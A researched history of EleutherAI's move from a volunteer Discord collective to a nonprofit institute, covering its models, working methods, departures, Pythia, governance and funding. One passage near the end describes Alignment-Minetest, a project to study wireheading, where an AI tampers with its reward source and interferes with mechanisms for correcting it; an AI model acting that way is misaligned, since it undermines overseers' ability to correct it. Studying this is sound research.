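# How EleutherAI went from a volunteer Discord group to a nonprofit institute in 2023

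## How EleutherAI did research as a volunteer group on Discord

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that builds and studies large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform where communities talk in topic rooms called channels. Until early 2023 it was not a legal entity. Volunteers ran it, many of them around day jobs, and anyone could join. The group released a widely used dataset and several record-size public models, but the limits of working this way later led it to hire staff and incorporate as the EleutherAI Institute.

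Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the server to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced earlier that year. EleutherAI recalled on its first anniversary that the idea came from a half-joking exchange on somebody else's Discord server. Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, from a project on GPT-3's predecessor. Nobody expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and the founders had little else to do.

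The founders wanted a public copy of GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released one. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that OpenAI offered the model only through a commercial interface and had licensed it exclusively to Microsoft. Researchers could send text in and get text back, but could not look at the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This ruled out most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who joined in the first summer and later became one of the institute's leaders, told the US Senate in writing that the founders felt withholding the technology held back research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

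The shortage lasted until at least April 2022, when *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) listed only five freely available GPT-type models or model families larger than GPT-2. Two of the five were EleutherAI's own, and a third did not run with the code its makers had published.

The group's first result was the Pile, a training dataset released on New Year's Day 2021. The volunteers assembled it because OpenAI had not released the text used to train GPT-3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and patents. One source, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site, drew copyright complaints years later. The group then released GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns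 in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. GPT-J, with 6 billion, followed in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, on 9 February 2022.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Leahy once told the newsletter The Batch, for its article *Language Models Want to Be Free*, that a copy of that size could be ready as early as August, but the group never built one. Its largest model was about a ninth of the size. The project still gave researchers a model they could open up and study. GPT-J did about as well on standard tasks as the GPT-3 version of similar size, and anyone could download it.

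### Open results and open work

*EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"* (2022) describes how the group operated. Five members, including a founder and a future head of the institute, wrote the paper: Jason Phang, Herbie Bradley, Leo Gao, Louis Castricato and Stella Biderman. They presented it at Broadening Research Collaborations, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

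The paper is the best single description of how the collective worked, written by insiders from their own experience. They had no control group, measured no outcomes, and did not survey members or count how many people joined, stayed or finished anything. Their descriptions of procedure are reliable, but their claims about its effects need more care.

The paper's subtitle distinguishes "open science" from "science in the open." Open science usually means publishing the products of research, such as papers, code, data and models, for anyone to use. The paper's historical example is from about twenty years earlier, when forty researchers resigned from the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a journal that charged for access, to support a free one. Science in the open also includes the work before publication. Planning, failed experiments, arguments about code and early guesses all happen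 where outsiders can read them and join in.

EleutherAI's open work sometimes drew little outside attention, as happened with the training of GPT-NeoX-20B. In late 2021 the team left live charts of the training run on a public web page without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first to spot it was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone ignored. More than a week passed before other users found the page again and began to ask about the model. The team also offered half-trained versions of the model to anyone who wanted to study how models change during training, but by its second retrospective it had received no serious requests.

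Phang and colleagues claim that EleutherAI was, to their knowledge, the only major research lab to work mainly in public view, and they compare it with three similar groups. BigScience, the international project that built the language model BLOOM, coordinated its work in an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which makes open image datasets, had a public Discord server but used many private threads, and it did a substantial part of its research on a second, private server before showing it to the public. Phang and colleagues regard ML Collective as a hub rather than a lab because it concentrated on training researchers and connecting them with one another. They add that none of the three gave comparable attention to alignment, the research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. EleutherAI's server had a section for technical alignment discussion and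 reading groups for beginners.

This is EleutherAI's own claim about its peers, and no outside comparison seems to exist. It also ranks the groups only on who may watch the work, and a project that keeps its chat closed to strangers can still let many of them join. On who takes part, BigScience has at least as good a claim to openness. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) put its contributors at over 1,000, from 66 countries and 250 organisations. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, used BigScience as one of their three cases of volunteer-led AI work that is open in a broader sense than free access to the results, though they were not neutral either, since one of them worked at Hugging Face, the company that coordinated BigScience. Whatever was true in 2022, EleutherAI is no longer alone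 in working publicly. Linåker and colleagues describe a newer project, Marin, that exposes its whole development process from the first day.

### How a project ran

EleutherAI had no formal membership, and anyone who took part and called themselves a member was one. The server had a few general discussion channels and a larger, changing set of project channels, all open to every visitor except a few for administration and moderation. The authors concede that having so few general channels made conversation chaotic, with several topics crossing at once, but they think it was worth it because people overheard work they would otherwise have missed. They compare the server to a lab where anyone can wander the halls and listen.

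Members started projects themselves. A new paper, or a question left over from earlier work, would prompt someone to try an experiment, usually alone. If it looked promising and others showed interest, that person recruited volunteers in the chat. Once the group had worked out what the project involved, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's donated compute, the processor time needed to train and study models. The project might then get its own channel, where the team talked and other people followed its progress and sometimes fixed a bug. When a project with substantial EleutherAI involvement was finished, the organisers announced it to the whole server.

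Almost all of this happened in writing, with few video or voice calls. A newcomer could search months of discussion and catch up alone, and people on opposite sides of the world could work on the same problem without being awake at the same time. The paper gives no rule for who approved requests for compute or who counted as an author. Presumably a few trusted people approved the compute requests, which would mean the group had an inner circle even though it had no formal membership.

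One example of this way of working is VQGAN-CLIP, a technique for making pictures from written descriptions. In early 2021 OpenAI had shown DALL-E, a system that did this, but had not released it. Katherine Crowson, an EleutherAI member, found an inexpensive way to get a similar result by joining two existing models. CLIP, which OpenAI had published, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. VQGAN turns a grid of numbers into a picture. Crowson's program starts from random noise, uses CLIP to measure how far the picture is from the requested text, adjusts VQGAN's numbers slightly to improve the match, and repeats this a few hundred times. Because a single measurement is noisy, the program scores many randomly cropped and distorted copies of the picture at each step and averages the results.

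Neither model needs any further training, so the method suited a group without money. By comparison, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) estimate in *VQGAN-CLIP* that a reduced version of GLIDE, OpenAI's next image system, took about 19,200 hours of training on a high-end graphics processor. Making one picture with VQGAN-CLIP took between three and sixteen minutes depending on the hardware, many times longer than with rival systems, but the program ran on processors that Google lent out free through a web page.

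Crowson's code was public from April 2021, a year before the paper. Other members added to it. Daniel Kornis devised a correction that removed unwanted textures, and Louis Castricato developed a way to edit only part of an image. A Discord user known as BoneAmputee built a bot that let anyone on the server use the method, running on computers lent by the cloud company CoreWeave. By July 2021 the bot had made over 35,000 images. People outside the group adapted the technique to take sound instead of text, and a materials engineering team used it in design work. Crowson and colleagues count more than a dozen commercial apps built on it and over 10 million uses.

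The early steps of the procedure went quickly and drew in strangers, much as Phang and colleagues describe. But the last step, publishing the paper, came about a year after the code, when the method was already famous and newer techniques were overtaking it.

### What working in public gained

Phang and colleagues argue that openness improved the conversation, sped up collaboration and let in people whom academic research would have kept out.

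The authors argue that conversations about interesting work attract people who know the subject. Researchers who had faced the same problems elsewhere came by and told the group what they had tried. Discord's association with gaming kept the tone light, and the authors think this made people more willing to share tentative guesses and negative results, which formal publications tend to leave out. This is plausible but hard to check without reading the logs.

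Speed has better support. Talk on the server could turn into an experiment within days, and the authors believe that this made people take the talk more seriously. One episode bears them out. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released a set of image models that it considered safe because they could produce only a fixed list of object types. Six days later a member had combined them with CLIP so that they drew whatever the user described. (The episode is also an argument for worrying about what fast, public tinkering can undo.)

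EleutherAI's researchers compare their method to open-source software, where strangers inspect the code, and they repeat the programmers' proverb that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fits the proverb poorly. Its code was public, but the team didn't notice an error in it until training was too far along to restart. The code applied two separate normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, where the design called for one shared step. Later tests on small models suggested that the error did no harm, and Black and colleagues reported it openly in their paper.

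The paper's evidence for its claim about newcomers is anecdotal. It describes people with little computer science background and no research experience becoming core contributors or project leaders within weeks. The public record supports this, at least in individual cases. Laurence Golding, a web developer, came from a Reddit post out of boredom, spent a month collecting and cleaning data, and is an author of both the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B papers. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate who described himself as a lurker, began helping in early 2021 and was one of the three lead authors of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper a little over a year later.

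Nobody recorded how many people arrived with the same hopes and left without fulfilling them. In the first retrospective, Horace He, another contributor, said that many people came in and offered to help, but he described "the people who stick around" as a different and smaller group. Years later the organisers started a mentored summer programme. EleutherAI said the idea came from a conversation about the stream of people joining the server who wanted to contribute, often with no research experience. This suggests that letting anyone join was not always enough to get newcomers contributing.

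EleutherAI's example alone cannot show that openness caused the group's success, though its members credit it "in large part". The group also had free chips, a goal that much of the field was discussing, and a pandemic that left capable people at home with spare time. BigScience and LAION did influential work in the same years while keeping much more of their process private. EleutherAI might still have done less in private, as its members clearly believe. Three years after the members' account, Linåker and colleagues found that nobody had yet systematically studied how such projects collaborate.

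### What went wrong, and the authors' answers

Phang and colleagues devote a frank section to drawbacks. Their most damaging admission is that volunteers who began a project with enthusiasm would slowly do less, deliver late or not deliver at all, and nobody could hold them to their commitments. Phang and colleagues respond that EleutherAI had been fortunate in its people and in having famous projects that attracted effort. They say it would have to find ways to encourage and reward good work in the long run, but they don't propose any.

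Nobody in the volunteer group was responsible for dull chores, and this had caused problems for some time. The finished GPT-Neo models sat on a hard drive for months because everyone was more interested in the next, bigger one. During the training of GPT-NeoX-20B, somebody had to move saved files by hand before the disk filled up, and the run crashed more than once because nobody remembered. By the time the paper appeared, the group could no longer rely on luck to get such chores done, since several leading members had already left for paid work elsewhere.

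Working in public also let others take ideas. A company or a well-funded university group could read about a promising experiment on the server, run it faster and publish it without credit. To counter this, EleutherAI's researchers say they cite their own tweets in papers to show who had an idea first, and use the blog to publish findings that will never become papers. They admit that this is not always enough and call the loss an acceptable sacrifice.

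That holds up fairly well for the group's mission, because if the aim is to spread knowledge, a stolen idea still spreads. It holds up less well for individuals, especially the newcomers EleutherAI is proudest of, who had no degree or post to fall back on and needed credit for their work. The paper cites no specific theft and gives no count, so the size of the problem is unknown. Credit can also be unclear when nobody has stolen anything, as with VQGAN-CLIP. Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it. Crowson and colleagues acknowledged this in print and offered to make him a co-author, but he declined.

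The last problem the group admits is that some information may do harm once it is public. It treats finished models differently from conversation, and says it seriously weighed the risks before major releases and had published its reasoning. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that safety research needs access to large models, and that since GPT-3 already existed without causing a catastrophe, another model of that scale would not cause one either. It adds that OpenAI's paper had already shown that such models were possible and simple to build, so no well-funded actor could be kept from having one. The group would not, however, release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

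The post's argument is open to dispute. Its estimate that over 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out is a guess. The absence of catastrophe is also little evidence about smaller harms such as spam or propaganda, which the post addresses separately by arguing that restricted access would not stop them. Still, the post made its argument in advance, about a decision that somebody could take or refuse.

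Chat offers no such moment of decision. The paper acknowledges that EleutherAI could not examine every message as it would a model, and relied on community norms to keep people careful. This is probably the weakest of its three answers. Norms work on people who care about their standing in a group, and this server had no membership to lose and an unknown number of silent readers. By the time a moderator judged a message unwise, anyone might have copied it. At least one founder, Leahy, seems to have wanted something firmer. When he left in 2022 to start the company Conjecture, EleutherAI joked that he wanted employees he could legally force to hang pictures of geese on the walls and to keep dangerous information to themselves.

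## Why the volunteers set up a nonprofit, and how

In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest language model that anyone could freely download. Over the following months, most of the group's leaders took up work elsewhere, and those who stayed sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Stella Biderman restarted research on the server in the second half of 2022. In March 2023, she announced that EleutherAI was becoming a nonprofit institute, with herself and two other members in charge.

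Much of the evidence for this period comes from EleutherAI's long second retrospective, which is undated and reads like an unfinished draft. One heading is a placeholder, and at least one sentence breaks off before its main clause. The retrospective describes events of December 2022 and looks ahead to 2023, so it was probably written around the turn of the year. Its writers knew who had left and why, but they were also describing their own recovery, and they give no figures for server activity.

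### How the server emptied

The retrospective calls April to July 2022 EleutherAI's "identity crisis". Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the three founders, had started Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Leo Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI to continue his alignment research, and Ben Wang went there to work on language models. Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with experience in text-to-image models.

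Louis Castricato left to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had recently used to train its language model InstructGPT. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Castricato saw nobody in open-source AI attempting this, and he was finding a single Discord channel too small for his research on preferences. He set up CarperAI in the spring of 2022. About eight months later it had 13 full-time workers, more than 40 volunteers and two published software libraries.

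Each departure also made the server less worth visiting, because people came to watch researchers at work and talk to them, even if they never joined a project. Stability AI let the image researchers it hired publish openly, and some kept collaborating with EleutherAI members, but their work gradually moved off the server. People who had come to follow that work had less to read and fewer researchers to ask. Active members also left for places with more activity, which made the server even quieter.

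Leahy gave a more positive account at the time. In April 2022, in comments on Conjecture's launch post, he conceded that he and Black had less time for EleutherAI, but said that its progress "doesn't seem to be slowing down". The slowdown may barely have begun by then. He also had reason to reassure people that his new company wasn't hurting EleutherAI.

Members kept doing research during the lull, but mostly on projects that somebody else organised. When it announced the institute, EleutherAI counted 28 papers by members in the previous 18 months, a period that includes the whole lull. BigScience led one of the papers that EleutherAI highlighted in the announcement, and EleutherAI describes its own part in another, on protein folding, as minor. The one major exception during the lull was the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, a method that was already a year old.

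The volunteers had also lost their original goal, which was to give researchers a public model like GPT-3. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place among public models, the largest of which matched GPT-3 in size. The retrospective gives this as a reason for the group's later change of direction. It probably also contributed to the lull, since nobody needed to come back to build such a model.

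### Two remedies for one problem

Leahy and Biderman concluded a few months apart that the group was too chaotic. Leahy had found that volunteers can't really be made to do boring work, which had already left finished models sitting on a hard drive. Biderman saw that the group would also struggle to keep people, because it taught volunteers skills that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, then asked them to use those skills for free.

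Leahy responded by starting a company, Conjecture. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that selling products as a for-profit business was the quickest way to raise investment while leaving researchers free. Venture capitalists invested, but the founders kept complete control. The company offered pay competitive with the largest technology firms, so it could assign dull work and compete for the people who did it well.

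Conjecture also reversed EleutherAI's publishing habits. Its staff would keep findings private by default and review each piece of work before sharing it, to guard against infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Leahy expected that research into making models safer would sometimes turn up ways of making them more powerful, and he said that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with such findings because its server was so open. He wanted people to share information only after a deliberate decision, since they could not take it back.

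He added that EleutherAI had never published everything either. The main difference was therefore that, by default, ideas stayed inside Conjecture, while any visitor to EleutherAI's server could read the ideas posted there.

Biderman wanted to pay people without giving up the open server. Companies that built language models had offered her jobs, but she felt it would be wrong to abandon open-source work. According to the retrospective, she spent the summer of 2022 working "quietly" on a plan for a nonprofit research institute. Working quietly was a little surprising for a group that made a point of planning in public, though it would be hard to negotiate people's pay in front of strangers.

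Setting up a nonprofit did more to address volunteers' lack of time than competition for staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away institute employees at three or four times their previous pay. The nonprofit could pay people to do open research, but it could not match those offers.

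### Getting research back onto the server

In August 2022, before the nonprofit existed, Biderman began trying to reverse the cycle that had emptied the server. She thought people would return if research was happening there. She opened a channel for her own project, Pythia, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects on the server too. Komatsuzaki worked on improving T5, a type of language model, and Crowson worked on diffusion models, which generate images. Biderman also helped current and former contributors find funding to work part-time on EleutherAI projects.

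Pythia is a family of language models built for studying how models learn. According to the retrospective, they ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, all smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI provides checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training, and the order in which the models were trained on their text. A researcher studying why models memorise some passages can find the first checkpoint that reproduces a passage and look up what the model had been trained on by then. Repeating the test on a larger model shows whether size makes a difference.

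Biderman had been thinking about Pythia for close to a year. Shivanshu Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf, whom she had met through BigScience, did much of the work of finishing it. BigScience had drawn members away from EleutherAI, but it also brought new people in. EleutherAI released the models on 16 December 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and about a dozen people had written to say how pleased they were. The half-trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B had attracted no such interest. This may be partly because Pythia came in a range of sizes, which allowed comparisons that were impossible with a single model.

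Pythia also suited a recovering volunteer group because, once the models existed, people could work on separate questions about memorisation, social bias or the effect of how often a fact appears in the training text. According to the retrospective, nearly a dozen people were soon writing papers on interpretability, and the original channel became so crowded that the organisers gave the subject its own section of the server.

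Nora Belrose's arrival is the best evidence for Biderman's theory. Belrose joined the server because a friend told her about the research in the Pythia channel. She then took over the Tuned Lens, a tool that shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. Biderman and two others had developed it in early 2022, but work stalled when one of them started a company and the others got busy. Belrose developed the idea into several new projects and later became the institute's lead researcher.

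Hers is only one case, and EleutherAI credits Stability AI with critical support during these months. Without knowing how many people received money, or how much, outsiders can't separate the effect of restarting projects from the effect of paying people to work on them.

### The announcement of March 2023

EleutherAI announced the institute on 2 March 2023. The announcement gave a milder reason than the chaos described in the retrospective, saying that most contributors could not keep up advanced AI research alongside a forty-hour job. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could keep full-time employees and plan longer projects. Purohit told the newspaper that a nonprofit could receive money from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. He said a nonprofit was "more on brand" than a business for a group that had begun by giving models away.

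Biderman set out the leadership roles in a Reddit post under her username, StellaAthena. She became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner became head of alignment, and Purohit became head of engineering. Leahy and Black formally stepped down as organisers, about a year after launching Conjecture. Leahy was to stay on as a board member, alongside Colin Raffel, a researcher at the University of North Carolina who had also come to EleutherAI through BigScience.

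The announcement said that "over twenty" regular contributors were now doing research full-time, but not who employed them. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* took this to mean that 20 scientists could now work full-time for EleutherAI, which is the natural reading but probably too strong.

Two of the three leaders had other jobs. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087* describes Purohit as EleutherAI's head of engineering, with a day job as a research engineer at Stability AI. In May 2023, in *How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs*, podcast host Lukas Biewald (2023) introduced Biderman as EleutherAI's executive director and a lead scientist at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm.

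The institute's payroll also looks too small for twenty full-time researchers. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, the institute spent about $1.18 million on pay and benefits in 2023. In 2024 it spent $1.95 million and reported 15 employees. It also reported seven overseas workers, who may already be counted among the 15. At the 2024 average per person, the 2023 spending would have paid nine to thirteen people for a full year.

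This estimate is rough, because salaries may have been lower at first. The institute could also have hired more people late in the year, but then somebody else was paying them in March. The "over twenty" most likely included people who did EleutherAI research while employed by Stability AI or elsewhere. The post's wording allows for this, but it led readers to overestimate how many people the new organisation itself employed.

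### From building models to studying them

EleutherAI also announced that it would shift its research focus to interpretability, alignment and how models learn, now that other groups were releasing large models.

The retrospective says that this "was always the plan", and some evidence supports that. While training GPT-NeoX-20B, the team insisted on keeping every checkpoint for later study, even though the files kept filling the disk. But necessity also played a part. Other organisations had already built much larger public models, and keeping up would have required far more compute than volunteers could expect anyone to donate.

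Readers of Biderman's Reddit post asked whether EleutherAI was giving up on large models. She said no, and Eric Hallahan, a lead author on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, explained that the group would still train its own when a research question required it. It soon did so for mathematics. Google had built Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in 2022 but had not let mathematicians use it. In her statement to the Senate, written in October 2023 or later, Biderman reported that EleutherAI and its collaborators had been reproducing Minerva and had just released their first mathematical models. EleutherAI's founders had started by trying to reproduce GPT-3 for much the same reason.

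Alignment work was harder to expand because many of the group's alignment researchers had moved to Conjecture and OpenAI. According to the retrospective, their departure left EleutherAI poorly placed to do alignment work other than interpretability. One new project, Alignment-Minetest, aimed to modify an open-source game engine so that researchers could look for wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. The concern was that a real system may be able to interfere with any mechanism for rewarding or correcting it, because that mechanism is part of the world the system acts in.

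### Becoming a legal charity

The March post said the group was "forming" an institute, which doesn't make clear whether the legal entity already existed. EleutherAI now dates its incorporation to early 2023. The tax data also list 2023, with Delaware as the state of incorporation, but don't include a day or month.

Tax exemption seems to have come months later. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a page in a commercial directory of nonprofits, dates the tax authority's ruling to November 2023. The institute's 2024 tax data confirm that it has 501(c)(3) status, the US exemption for charities, but don't show when it began, so the directory is the only source for the November date. If that date is right, the institute spent most of its first year waiting for a decision. Donors may still have been able to deduct gifts made during the wait, since US rules normally backdate the exemption to the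 day a charity was formed if it applies within 27 months.

The board had changed by the following year. The 2024 data list three voting members: Biderman, Raffel and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. The tax form requires a charity to name everyone who served as a director during the year, so Leahy, who is not listed, must either have left before 2024 or never have taken the seat. The institute does not make its governing documents public.

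## Who paid for the institute, and how independent it was

As a volunteer collective, EleutherAI needed computers more than money, and companies lent it computers for free. The institute also had to pay salaries. It raised about $4.8 million in its first two years, and about 90% or more of that came from at most six private donors. Biderman says it also turned down a far larger sum from an investor who wanted it to stop being a charity.

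### Free processors, 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI's first support was free use of Google's chips. Researchers can apply to Google's TPU Research Cloud for clusters of more than 1,000 processors, and according to Analytics India Magazine, Google charges nothing to those it accepts. Leahy already had access, and at first the group turned down offers of money. Training large models on the chips took the volunteers a lot of work, which EleutherAI remembers mainly as torment, because they had to write GPT-Neo with Google's TensorFlow software and an even more obscure library on top of it.

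On 2 January 2021, CoreWeave, a company that rents out processors over the internet, offered to supply the graphics processors for a model the size of GPT-3. Neither side would pay the other. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company very publicly, publish the model's weights, and distil the model by training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it. Biderman told members of the Discord server that the group had planned to distil and publish anyway, and that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

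The deal made the group's timetable depend on CoreWeave's. In the first half of 2021 the volunteers had code that could train a model as large as GPT-3, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware. While they waited, they trained GPT-J on spare Google chips. CoreWeave finished the cluster later that year, and according to EleutherAI, the team then needed two weeks of trial and error to get the cluster's network to perform well.

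Besides the thanks and the published model, CoreWeave got a small, temporary advantage from its sponsorship. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before it released the weights, and in the meantime it sent people to goose.ai, a new service for running language models that CoreWeave had built with another company, Anlatan. Goose.ai seems to have been the only public place to try the model until anyone could download the weights.

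Stability AI became an important backer in the second half of 2022, when it supported Biderman's effort to restart research on the Discord server. EleutherAI does not say how much Stability AI contributed.

### Six backers and an objection

When the institute launched in March 2023, Biderman thanked six donors by name on Reddit, posting as StellaAthena. The Decoder listed the same six. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that two of them, Hugging Face and Stability AI, gave money. Nobody published any amounts, and for three of the six there is no public statement of whether they gave money or compute.

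| Backer | Who they are | What they are known to have given |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Developer of image and language models | Money, and support during the 2022 reorganisation |
| Hugging Face | Host of AI models and maker of software tools | Money |
| CoreWeave | Renter of processors | Processors for GPT-NeoX-20B; its gift to the institute is unclear |
| Lambda Labs | Renter of processors | Unknown |
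| Nat Friedman | Former chief executive of GitHub, a site for sharing code | Unknown |
| Canva | Maker of online design software | Unknown |

When the institute launched, Kyle Wiggers, a reporter at the technology news site TechCrunch, raised the concern that Stability AI and Hugging Face, both venture-backed companies, might influence the research they were paying for. Whole Whale's *EleutherAI Seeks To Make Open-Source AI Research a Nonprofit Enterprise*, a short summary of the TechCrunch article, reports that the institute aimed to stay independent despite the donations.

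In its launch announcement, EleutherAI said that charitable donations and grants would fund the institute, but it set out no rule about what donors could ask for in return. It did promise to keep its Discord server open and its research public. This gives some protection against a sponsor who wants to stop a project halfway, because everyone following the project would see it happen. It gives much less protection against a sponsor who influences which projects start, because those conversations can happen in private.

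The strongest reason to question the institute's independence is its relationship with Stability AI. The company gave it money and employed Purohit, one of the institute's three leaders. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, also held one of the three votes on the institute's board in 2024. The launch announcement named only Leahy and Raffel as directors, but said the board would "include" them, so Mostaque may have been a member from the start. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, lists him among EleutherAI's leadership as Stability AI's chief executive, a job he left in March 2024.

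The tax data on Siviq list two of the three directors as independent. Biderman was on the payroll, so these must be Mostaque and Raffel. But the tax form defines independence mostly by whether a director takes pay from the charity or does business with it, so a director who is a major donor can still count as independent.

The institute has a conflict-of-interest policy. A director with a conflict may not vote, and the other directors can also exclude that person from the discussion. On a board of three, this leaves two people to decide. Biderman sends out the annual questionnaire about conflicts and reviews the answers, presumably including her own. The institute doesn't publish the policy, and no independent accountant audited its 2024 accounts.

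There is no public evidence that Stability AI misused its position. The institute focused on interpretability and how models learn, which a sponsor seeking a product would be unlikely to choose. Biderman also criticised her sponsors' industry in her statement to the Senate. Without naming any company, she complained that companies were withholding essential details of how they trained their models, even when they released the models openly.

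Sponsors' influence is harder to rule out where they and the institute wanted the same thing. CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the processors that people need to run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. Both kinds of business grow when free models spread, but EleutherAI had already planned to release free models before it had any corporate sponsors except Google. The sponsors' and the institute's interests also overlapped on policy. Biderman mainly asked the Senate for legal clarity on copyright and AI training, and she said that access to training data mattered to companies as well as to researchers and auditors. She would very likely have asked for this without any corporate donors, because EleutherAI had built and published the Pile. Outsiders could detect a sponsor's influence only on a question where its interests clearly differed from the institute's, and no dispute over such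 a question seems to have become public.

### Money from government and foundations

The institute also found support outside the AI industry, in the form of computing power that no cloud company controlled. Biderman told the Senate that EleutherAI, the Canadian research institute Mila and LAION together held the only major grant for AI research on the US government's largest supercomputer. They worked with staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to make language model training possible on two of its machines, Summit and Frontier. She didn't say how much computing time the grant provided or how the three groups shared it.

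The largest grant with a published amount came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2023 the foundation recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire people to help her. That averages about $660,000 a year, more than a fifth of the institute's annual budget, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy put at under $3 million. Belrose's pay and benefits came to about $165,000 in 2024, which would leave nearly $500,000 a year for colleagues and other costs.

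The grant is for one programme and, in effect, for one person, Belrose. Biderman could not simply spend it on maintaining datasets or on keeping an engineer who worked on something else. If Belrose left, the institute would presumably have to renegotiate the grant.

The research agenda predated Open Philanthropy's grant. Belrose had already been working on interpretability at EleutherAI for about a year. Biderman later said the application was very easy once the two sides realised they were interested in the same questions.

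Leahy had earlier asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which also pays for work on AI risk, to support EleutherAI. One of the fund's managers later recalled that it declined because the group seemed mostly to be making AI more capable, but told Leahy it would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people. Neither funder had anything to sell, but both affected what the group could do, because each would fund only some of its interests.

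By February 2025 the institute also had a grant from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network has its own financial tie to the AI industry. The Chronicle reports that it bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated goal of helping to maintain the company's ethical commitments. Anthropic is one of the companies that hire away EleutherAI's staff.

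### How few donors there were

Siviq's tax data give the institute's total income, though not the donors' names.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,960,567 | $2,808,142 |
| Spending | $1,348,902 | $2,574,843 |
| Surplus | $611,665 | $233,299 |

Apart from $47 in interest, all of the institute's income was gifts and grants. It had no debts and ended 2024 with $844,964 in assets, enough for about four months at that year's rate of spending. The institute also passes money on to community projects, over $1 million in total according to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*.

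The tax form includes a calculation of how much of the charity's support came from the general public, which gives an idea of how many large donors there were. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total income over the period, or about $95,000 across the two years. Anything above that goes into a separate total.

Donors gave EleutherAI $4.17 million above the $95,000 limit per donor, leaving $595,000 of public support. Each donor who exceeded the limit accounts for $95,000 of that $595,000, so there were at most six such donors. Including the first $95,000 from each, these one to six donors gave between about 90 and 99.5 per cent of all the money. The institute spent only $36,502 on fundraising in 2024, mostly on senior staff time, which also fits a charity that deals with a few large donors.

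With so few donors and four months of reserves, the institute could quickly lose staff if one donor left. It will also have a legal reason to find more donors. US charities of its type must normally get at least a third of their support from the public, or a tenth if they can show other signs of broad backing. EleutherAI's figure was about 12.5 per cent. The test doesn't apply in a charity's first five years, so the institute has until 2028 to raise it. If it then failed the test, it could become a private foundation, with stricter rules.

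These figures probably understate how much the institute relied on others, because charities don't report free use of other people's computers as income. In 2024 the institute spent $69,450 on information technology, which is very little for an organisation that trains language models, so most of its compute must have come from partners and donors. Outsiders can't tell how much came from companies and how much from the government's supercomputers.

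### The $100 million offer

Biderman told the Chronicle that when she asked foundations for money, they wanted to know how they could be sure she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI". OpenAI had also begun as a nonprofit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors a limited profit.

According to the Chronicle, Biderman turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if its leaders gave up its 501(c)(3) status, which bars it from paying profits to owners. The sum was more than 30 times the institute's annual budget.

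The story appears to rest on her account alone. The Chronicle doesn't name the investor, quote anyone else about the offer or give a date beyond "not long ago". The offer was also a promise to raise money, which is less certain than money in hand. But it is plausible, since investors were putting billions into AI companies and EleutherAI's researchers had rare experience. If it happened as she described, it is good evidence that she would not convert the institute for money. It is much weaker evidence on TechCrunch's question, because a sponsor can influence a charity's research without changing its legal form.

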